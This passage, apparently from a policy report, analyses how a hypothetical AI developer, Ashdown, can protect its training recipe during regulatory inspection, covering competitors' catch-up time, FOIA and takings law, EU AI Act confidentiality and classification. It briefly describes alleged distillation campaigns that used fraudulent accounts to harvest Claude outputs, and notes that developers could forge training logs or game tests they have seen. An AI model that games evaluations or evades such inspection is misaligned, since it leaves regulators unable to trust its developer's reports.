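Much of what a competitor might want is already public. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several projects that publish their training data and code along with the model, including OLMo, SmolLM and Pythia. Commercial developers publish a good deal too. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 described the training stages, the reward rules and two failed approaches, though DeepSeek did not release the training data. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described its optimiser and how it generated tool-use examples. Architecture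 is probably the least secret part of a recipe. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the designs of ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) from January and February 2026 alone.

Competitors also replicated reasoning training quickly. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which showed how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared closed and open models on the same tests. An updated R1 matched the score of o1-preview in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

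Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each generation of models. That trend is based on three generations and depends on which models they chose. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agent tests, and an open model took 6 months to pass it, which is well over half of 8.5 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

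A competitor can also learn from a finished model without seeing the recipe, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made broader allegations. It says that distillation significantly shortened development and cut its cost, and calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the data obtained this way. The advisory's details need some care, because it lists GPT-5 among the sources for R1 and another DeepSeek model, but GPT-5 came out months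 after the original R1.

Distillation lowers the value of secrets that show up in a model's answers. Ashdown's customers can already collect thousands of examples of how its model interprets contracts, but not the documents that Ashdown's filters rejected or the experiments it abandoned.

Some competitors lack the computing power to benefit fully from a leak. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. Both changes pay off more in larger runs. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. The researchers trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large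 runs are extrapolations.

A small company would gain little from stealing this kind of method, but a well-funded laboratory would gain more than tests at Ashdown's scale suggest. The finding is therefore reassuring only if Ashdown's likely competitors are small.

### What a short lag can't settle

Epoch AI's four-month lag measures how long a competitor took to reach a similar score, which it may have done with a different method or more computing power. Using the lag as h in the formula therefore wouldn't show that secrets lose most of their value within a year.

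The short lag may also reflect leaks. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. If the allegation is right, part of that speed came from copying, and a competitor without access to Claude would have taken longer. Better protection would then be worth more than the short lag suggests. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own and that benchmark data can't separate those advances from the gains due to distillation.

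The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be training for the public tests. These comparisons also measure from the date a closed model goes on sale, by which time its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

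Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that customers keep paying for the best closed models because those models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. Some of that lead would survive a leak. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by using reinforcement learning on feedback from their users. A competitor that stole the code would still lack the users who provide that feedback.

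The regulator therefore can't use industry averages to predict how long a particular secret will last. It can learn more by asking Ashdown whether anyone has published the method, whether a customer could infer it from the model's answers, how long Ashdown has used it, and how many people who know it have left. A two-year-old method is unlikely to need a secure enclave if three former employees who know it now work for competitors.

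### Ranking Ashdown's secrets

The table ranks the parts of Ashdown's recipe from the most to the least costly to leak.

| Part of the recipe | What a competitor would gain | Could it get this elsewhere? | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters and synthetic-data code | Better training data at once, from a few files | Rarely; developers seldom publish them | Whether tool-use data got through, and where it came from |
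| Reward design: tasks and graders | A tested way to train the same skills | Partly, by distilling the model | Proof that each episode was one response |
| Failed experiments | The cost of the trials it can skip | Hardly ever | That each job existed, what type it was, and whether its weights survived |
| Data mix | A good starting point for its own mix | Partly, from published mixes | Whether the mix includes tool-use data |
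| Numerical settings | A modest saving in most cases | Often | Enough to re-run a stretch of training |
| Architecture | Little, unless the design is new | Usually | The same |
| Episode structure | Almost nothing | Yes | All of it |
| Stage list | Almost nothing | Yes | All of it |

The evidence for this order is better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes to architecture and settings improved efficiency less than 2-fold. They cite estimates of up to 3-fold for better data selection, which would save $267 million on a $400 million run, but they consider those estimates highly uncertain. Ranking reward design and failed experiments high rests more on judgement, because an outsider has few other ways to learn about either and both take a lot of work to reproduce. Ashdown might reasonably move a part up or down. A new architecture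 that halves its running costs, for example, belongs near the top. If a government wants to keep a method secret for security reasons, the method's commercial rank no longer determines how to handle it.

The inspector can have the bottom two rows in full. Knowing that Ashdown trained in three stages, or that every rewarded episode had one response, would save a competitor almost nothing. But the proof of these facts is sometimes in the valuable files.

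The same log entries record both episode structure and reward design, so an inspector who reads a sample in full will see some tasks. Reading 200 tasks out of 50,000 exposes only 0.4 per cent of them. Reading the grader is riskier because one grader may score thousands of tasks, so a single file could reveal most of the reward design.

Ashdown has to account for tool-use data, and its data filters are relevant to that. If one filter removes tool logs, it is evidence in Ashdown's favour and has little commercial value, so Ashdown could show it to the inspector and keep the others sealed. The inspector would still need to check the filtered data, since a filter in the code might never have run.

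To be complete, the job register has to include failed experiments, because Ashdown could label a forbidden run a failure and reuse its weights. The inspector needs to know how much computing power each failed job used, what type of training it was and what happened to its weights, but not the test results that made Ashdown give up. Even a job's name can reveal what Ashdown tried. Ashdown should give its jobs neutral numbers from the start, because renaming them before an inspection would look like tampering.

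## Securing legal confidentiality before handing anything over

Ashdown most wants to protect its data filters, its reward design and the record of its failed experiments. Once any of these is on a regulator's server, Ashdown depends on the law to keep it secret. Its lawyers can do far more to protect this information before Ashdown hands it over than afterwards, because US courts consider what the government promised when it received the information.

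### Public requests for the recipe

If Ashdown's regulator is a US federal agency, anyone, including Ashdown's competitors, can ask for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person.

For more than forty years, courts generally treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for figures on the food benefits redeemed at individual grocery stores. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the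 government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required. A later decision, *The Washington Post v. U.S. Small Business Administration*, declined to require one in every case, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Ashdown should still get the assurance in writing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies to ask whether the submitter keeps the information private, and then whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. An agency's past treatment of similar records can imply that assurance. But Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) points out that an agency can also explicitly notify submitters that it will not keep their information confidential. Such a notice could weaken Ashdown's claim even if it is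 only a sentence on a website that nobody at Ashdown has read.

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold records but does not require it to. That requirement comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The act covers formal agency decisions to disclose as well as leaks. According to the Legal Information Institute's text of the statute, the penalty is removal from office and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine for an individual is ordinarily at most $100,000, and prosecutions are rare. The act generally does not cover state officials or private auditors, so their duty of confidentiality must come from other laws or a contract.

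Competitive harm still matters in some FOIA cases. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt records only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests. The government can argue that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits disclosure, but Ashdown would be safer if it explained the harm file by file. Ashdown could do this easily for the data filters, but it would be nearly impossible for the list of training stages.

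A 1987 executive order generally requires federal agencies to warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential. The company can object and, if the agency persists, ask a court to block the release. Companies bring these "reverse FOIA" suits under the Administrative Procedure Act because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Trade Secrets Act gives them no right to sue.

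An agency can also avoid obtaining the records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research, because the agency had never exercised its right to see the data. If an inspector reads Ashdown's reward code on Ashdown's premises and leaves with two pages of notes, probably only the notes are agency records.

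### The promise in force at submission

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on what the government owes a company whose secrets it reveals. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when judging competitors' applications. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them for public use. Whether disclosing or using Monsanto's secrets would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them.

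| Date of submission | Promise in force | Would later disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the amended law, including ten years' exclusive use of some data | No, if the amended law allowed it |

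The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout, but the Court held that it "is not a guarantee of confidentiality" to those who submit data. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the oldest data as a taking too. Under the majority's rule, Ashdown needs an express promise of confidentiality, preferably based on a statute or regulation, because US courts seldom hold the government to promises that its officials had no authority to make. Ashdown should also mark its secrets when it submits them.

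The promise also has to limit how the regulator uses the material. Monsanto objected to the EPA relying on its data to approve competitors' products, which could harm Monsanto even if no competitor saw the data. Ashdown's regulator might similarly use Ashdown's graders to test another company's model, and a promise not to publish the graders would not prevent that.

If the government breaks its promise, the company can expect compensation but may be unable to stop the disclosure. When Monsanto challenged the pesticide law, the Court set aside the lower court's injunction and left the law in force, because Monsanto could seek compensation through arbitration and then under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the federal government. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) incorrectly states that the Court struck down part of the law.

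After *Monsanto*, regulators can instead decline to promise confidentiality. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, suggests this when a company submits information in return for a benefit such as a licence, so that the regulator could publish the information later if the public needed it. Some scholars object that the government can't make a company give up its property rights to get a licence. The law is unsettled, partly because there are few cases. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients, even though no one had expressly promised the company secrecy. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law failed.

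xAI is now making similar arguments against California. A state law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend enforcement against xAI during the case. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* says the takings claim was too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

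xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, that the case in the lower court is on hold and that developers still have to publish the summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

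Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI can show a taking. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and disclosing similar details would rarely give away a trade secret. xAI's argument is stronger for models already on the market, because the law covers models released since January 2022 and developers can't undo those releases.

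A confidential inspection is easier to defend than a public summary because competitors don't see the result. But Ashdown can learn from xAI's difficulty by describing its secrets specifically. A judge can assess a claim to "the rule in file 212 that rejects duplicated contract clauses, which took eleven months to develop" more easily than a claim to "our training methods."

### Redaction under state AI laws

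California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal mainly with catastrophic risks from the largest models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each of Ashdown's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, its 9.6 million chip-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The laws are still useful to Ashdown as examples of how legislators handle secrets in safety documents.

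Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't designate an official to read that text routinely, so the attorney general would probably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

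SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents (DLA Piper, 2025).

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials more access. It let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought most of it closer to SB 53, so descriptions of the earlier access clause are not a reliable guide for developers.

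In Illinois, an independent auditor also reads the developer's material. SB 315 requires yearly outside audits and sets rules on access, retention and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Illinois bill that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 would also have required the auditor to check whether the developer followed the redaction rules. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by developers, with much else to check, would have the interest or expertise to judge disputed claims of secrecy.

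A state agency's files come under state records law, where the Argus Leader ruling does not apply. New York's law protects trade secrets, but it protects other commercial information only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive injury. Illinois requires a claim of confidentiality and a showing of competitive harm. If Ashdown's regulator is a state agency, Ashdown's submission has to explain the harm, even where a federal agency might not ask for that explanation.

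### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

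These duties matter most under Article 92, which lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Article 78 binds these experts as well as the officials because it covers everyone involved in applying the act. The US Trade Secrets Act would not normally cover such outside experts.

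The necessity rule also gives a developer grounds to negotiate. If the AI Office evaluated Ashdown's model under Article 92 to find out whether rewarded episodes had more than one step, Ashdown could argue that the Office needs the episode boundaries and tool-call logs but not the filter code. The Office might reply that it can't tell what is necessary until it has seen more. Article 92 allows the two sides to hold a structured dialogue before the Office requests access, and that is a good time to settle the question.

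Article 78 has exceptions. It refers to EU trade secrets law, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also preserves criminal-law duties to provide information, and lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements. A separate regulation on public access to EU documents protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

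If the Commission leaks a secret, the developer can sue it for damages in the EU courts. The developer has to prove a sufficiently serious breach, actual loss and a causal link between them. The causal link may be hard to prove if several people had the file.

### Drug master files as a model for recipes

Some of the secrets in a recipe belong to other companies. Martinez (2025) notes that SB 53's redaction clause covers the developer's own trade secrets, leaving it unclear how much a developer may redact to protect a supplier's. The developer may breach a confidentiality agreement if it redacts too little and risks a penalty from the regulator if it redacts too much. Ashdown would face a similar problem if it bought tool-use data from a supplier that refused to explain how it made the data.

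In drug regulation, a company that makes an ingredient can file its manufacturing process with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a drug master file, without showing it to the customer that makes the finished medicine. The supplier sends the FDA a letter authorising it to consult the file for that customer's application, and gives the customer a copy of the letter to include. The FDA reviews the file when an application relies on it, but does not approve or reject the file itself. If the FDA finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only that the file has deficiencies.

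For recipes, Ashdown's data supplier would file an account of how it produced the data, including whether any records came from a model trained by agentic reinforcement learning. Ashdown would cite that file in its declaration, so the regulator could trace the data's origin without Ashdown learning the supplier's methods. Ashdown could file its own recipe the same way, and a bank required to buy only compliant tools could then cite the file without seeing it.

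The customer has to trust a file it can't read. Ashdown's declaration could fail because of something its supplier did, and Ashdown would learn only that the supplier's file had a fault. European medicines regulators reduce this problem by splitting the equivalent file in two. The medicine maker receives an open part with the information it needs to take responsibility for its product, and only the regulator receives the closed part. A data supplier's open part could state that no agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote any of the records, and the closed part would contain the evidence.

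A master file keeps the supplier's secret from its customer but gives the regulator a full copy. The file also contains only what the supplier chose to write. The FDA can inspect the factory to check it, and a regulator of AI training would need a comparable way to check the file against what happened on the cluster. The procedure therefore suits the origins of data and other facts that can stay in a document better than reward code, which the regulator may not need to hold.

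### Where legal protection runs out

The first gap is litigation, because a FOIA exemption is not a privilege in court. Customers who sue Ashdown can try to obtain the inspection file through discovery. So can a competitor that challenges its own inspection and claims the regulator treated Ashdown more gently. Judges can limit who sees trade secrets, often to outside lawyers and experts, but Ashdown might not be a party to the case. Ashdown should therefore require the regulator to notify it of any demand for the file in time to ask the judge for protection.

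Legislators can also ask for the file. FOIA's exemptions give an agency no authority to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing or on the floor. An agency can ask a committee to read the material in private, but it cannot stop the committee from publishing it. In California, the attorney general and the state's emergency services office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 requires them to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets when they do so, which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

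Agencies also share files with each other. A secret that moves from a federal agency to a state one comes under a different records law, and officials at the second agency may not know what the first one promised. The original agreement can require any recipient to accept the same terms in writing before receiving anything. Where a statute compels the sharing, Ashdown can only ask for notice and for an extract containing no more than the statute requires.

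Hackers can still steal information that an agency has promised to keep confidential. In 2016, intruders broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before publication. The commission later alleged that traders made more than $4 million by using them. Confidentiality law does little after such a theft. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who disclose secrets, but probably not those who protect a server badly. A company may also struggle to show that a hack was a taking, since the government didn't choose to use the information.

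If the government publishes a company's trade secret, the company may have a claim for damages. In 2005, a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the drug maker Jerome Stevens to pursue a claim alleging that the FDA had posted the company's manufacturing secrets online. The court held that the agency had no discretion to disclose trade secrets, so the usual immunity for discretionary decisions did not apply. A state agency may be harder to sue, because states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court.

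Money is a poor substitute for the secret, though. The Supreme Court observed in *Monsanto* that the owner of a trade secret loses its property interest in the data once others have the data or are allowed to use it. Competitors who download a file from a government website have usually done nothing wrong. Ashdown would also have to prove its loss, which is hard when the same method is worth far more to a large competitor than to a small one. Ashdown and the regulator could agree before the inspection on how to value the secret, but the regulator might lack authority to commit public money that way.

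### The case against broad secrecy claims

Strong confidentiality can hide dangers as well as training recipes. In the 2025 article, Hattingh argues that nearly any information can qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret, even the fact that a developer is working on a particular capability. Companies have claimed fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences as trade secrets. A developer can redact something the public needs to know because it really is a trade secret, or something embarrassing because nobody is likely to challenge the claim.

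Promises of secrecy may also restrict future governments. Hattingh warns that if legislators protect every trade secret in AI safety documents now, companies could later say they invested relying on that protection. A new disclosure rule would then look more like a taking.

Justice Breyer raised a related concern in the Argus Leader case. Joined by two other justices, he argued that the government should withhold a business's information from the public only if the business keeps it secret, the government has promised to do the same, and its release would cause genuine harm. Without the harm requirement, the two could agree to withhold whatever they like. In an inspection, for example, a regulator that missed 40 forbidden training episodes would have its own reasons to call the records confidential.

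These objections apply more to the inspector's findings than to the recipe. The public has little use for Ashdown's filter code, and an inspector can read it if necessary. But the rule, the claims, the standard for passing and the verdict should never count as trade secrets. The fact that a violation occurred shouldn't either, even if the file that proves it stays sealed.

Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting information in public safety documents solely because it is a trade secret, if the public needs that information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to disclose the information. Ashdown's regulator could use the same procedure for its inspection report, with a neutral reviewer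 in place of the attorney general if the regulator's own conduct is in question.

Someone also has to penalise false claims of secrecy. US law on hazardous chemicals lets the public petition the EPA to review a claim that a chemical's identity is secret, and it set a penalty of $25,000 for each frivolous claim. SB 53 forbids certain false or misleading statements, and ZwillGen notes that misleading disclosures can now lead to civil liability. A fixed $25,000 penalty might deter a small company, but a large developer with something to hide would willingly pay it.

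Ashdown's regulator could charge Ashdown the full cost of reviewing any confidentiality claim that fails, and impose a much larger fine if Ashdown knowingly used secrecy to hide a violation. It should not fine honest mistakes, because it can be hard to tell whether a method is generally known, and a company that fears a fine for every failed claim may leave real secrets unmarked.

### Terms to settle before submission

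Ashdown and its regulator should agree on these terms in writing before any file moves:

1. The legal basis for the regulator's promise of confidentiality, and the official with authority to make it.
2. A numbered list of secrets, with the reason each is valuable and the harm its release would cause. The list itself needs protection, since it would guide a thief to the best files.
3. The permitted use, which is checking the four claims. Any use in research, procurement or the inspection of another company needs Ashdown's consent.
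4. Which files the regulator may copy and which it may only view.
5. The people who may see each file, including contractors, and the law or contract that binds each of them.
6. At least ten working days' notice before any release, where the law allows it, and the court in which Ashdown can object.
7. The procedure when a court, a legislature or another agency asks for a file.
8. Where the regulator will store the files, and how soon it has to report a breach. Twenty-four hours is reasonable for the data filters and reward code.
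9. The date when the regulator will return or delete the files. Federal agencies can't destroy records whenever they like, so the date has to fit the agency's approved retention schedule.
10. What the regulator will publish whatever the verdict, who decides disputes over redactions, and the penalty for a frivolous claim.
11. The remedy for a leak, including how to value the loss if the regulator has authority to agree on that.
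12. What happens to files already submitted if the law changes. Ashdown should ask for the old promise to continue to cover them.

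## Dealing with methods a government may classify

Ashdown's agreement with its regulator assumes that Ashdown can show its secrets, such as its reward code, to any inspector it trusts. If the government classified the code, Ashdown would lose that choice. Inspectors would need security clearances and the classifying agency's agreement that their work required access. They would have to read the code in an approved room, and the agency would review their report before publication.

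A government might want to classify a method that makes models much better at something with military uses, such as finding flaws in software, even if the method came from a civilian project. For example, a grader that teaches a model to catch inconsistencies in contracts might work just as well for teaching it to catch them in intercepted letters.

### What existing US law covers

Most US classification rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if its release could damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. One covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so a training method could qualify.

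Under the 2009 order, the government can classify information only if it owns, produced, commissioned, or controls it. An earlier White House order defined "control" narrowly, as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, and the 2009 order keeps that definition. It therefore doesn't cover reward code that Ashdown wrote at its own expense.

A government contract could change that, because a method that Ashdown developed for the Department of War would count as commissioned. The order also requires contractors, grantees and licensees to protect anything they come up with that they believe needs classifying, and to send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

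An inspection can also create classified information. If an agency analyses Ashdown's code, it may be able to classify the analysis, although Ashdown's copy of the code stays unclassified. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual conditions. For example, an inspector's comparison of five developers' unclassified recipes might be classified.

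The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If the official can't set an earlier date for declassification, classification normally lasts ten years, but it can last up to 25. Either is a long time for a training method, given how quickly competitors catch up.

The Commissioner of Patents can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency head believes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. According to the statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, this applies even if the government has no property interest in the invention. PolicyRisk's *Title 35, §181* explains that an order lasts a year and is renewable, but an order in force during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency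 ends. Inventors can claim compensation. Ashdown can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, as companies that rely on trade secrets already do.

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest, making "restricted data" secret from the moment of creation, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. Restricted data covers nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The act could therefore cover weapons data in a training set, but not a way of training a model.

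Export controls apply to private technology even if no one has classified it. Under the Export Administration Regulations, letting a foreign citizen who isn't a permanent US resident see controlled technology or source code counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. If Ashdown's reward code were controlled, letting a British inspector read it on a screen in Ohio would be an export to Britain. Whether Ashdown needed a licence would depend on the code and the country. The control list doesn't cover most know-how about training language models, but exports to embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations usually need a licence even for unlisted technology. Published information is generally exempt.

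The Commerce Department could add training methods to its export control list without asking Congress. In January 2020, it used its procedure for temporary controls on newly important technology to cover software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Export controls don't stop Americans from seeing controlled technology, so they would keep out a foreign inspector but not a US auditor.

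Of these laws, only export controls are likely to affect Ashdown today, unless it takes a government contract, applies for a patent or trains on nuclear secrets. The government would need a new statute to classify a method that a private developer created with its own money.

### Proposals to classify frontier methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories should guard their methods like military secrets, with security clearances and researchers working in secure facilities. He also expected the government to take over the most advanced work. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If the government paid for such a programme, the 2009 order would already cover its methods.

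Congress could go further and pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, which would make certain methods secret from the moment they were created. The main argument for such a law is that a researcher can now publish a discovery before any official has heard of it, and the law would make that illegal. The covered methods would be hard to define, because "methods that make models much more capable" would include a good part of computer science, whereas nuclear weapons data is a fairly narrow subject. Ordinary researchers might break the law without knowing it, and courts might well find that it violated freedom of speech.

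Classification would also exclude many AI researchers, because security clearances normally go only to US citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, among top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but a laboratory that had to clear everyone would still lose many researchers, and some would take what they know to other countries.

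Large companies could cope with the rules more easily than small ones because they can afford secure buildings and staff to handle clearances. A start-up might spend a year developing a method and then learn that it was classified. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to find mistakes in classified methods. If proof-of-learning had been classified, for example, inspectors might still be relying on logs that a developer can forge.

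### The unpublished review framework

The US government has already made part of its AI review process secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up the voluntary pre-release vetting, also told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Participating developers and the government together select the "trusted partners" that get early access to those models. The order calls for protecting the developers' intellectual property and says it must not be read as a basis for compulsory licensing.

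The White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

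The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. The first release ran to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list. One record is the seven-page framework itself, and another 28 are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld the messages partly as classified and partly as confidential business information, because it had drawn the partners' names from companies' customer lists.

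Those messages show how commercial and state secrets can end up in the same document. The same could happen to Ashdown if it gave an agency its list of data suppliers and the agency used the list in a classified assessment. Ashdown would still be free to publish the list, but it might not be allowed to read the assessment.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge could still test them, because the national security exemption depends on proper classification under the 2009 order, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*.

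More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president in September to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some portions may need to stay secret but argues that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. The groups warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and they say Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) makes Protect Democracy's stronger claim that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim may be overstated, since the June order describes the process as voluntary, but outsiders can't check whether the framework follows the order.

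The risk that developers will game a test they have seen justifies withholding the test questions, but not information about who qualifies for review, how long it takes or how to contest the result.

Secrecy also makes the independence of the reviewers more important. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to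 the White House*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. AP did not report any altered findings, but the centre no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would have trouble noticing any.

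In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears among British officials that only Washington would review frontier models. Earlier in the year, according to the think tank CEPA, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. CEPA adds that governments around the world don't want to depend on classified US assessments.

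### Three inspectors and one classified grader

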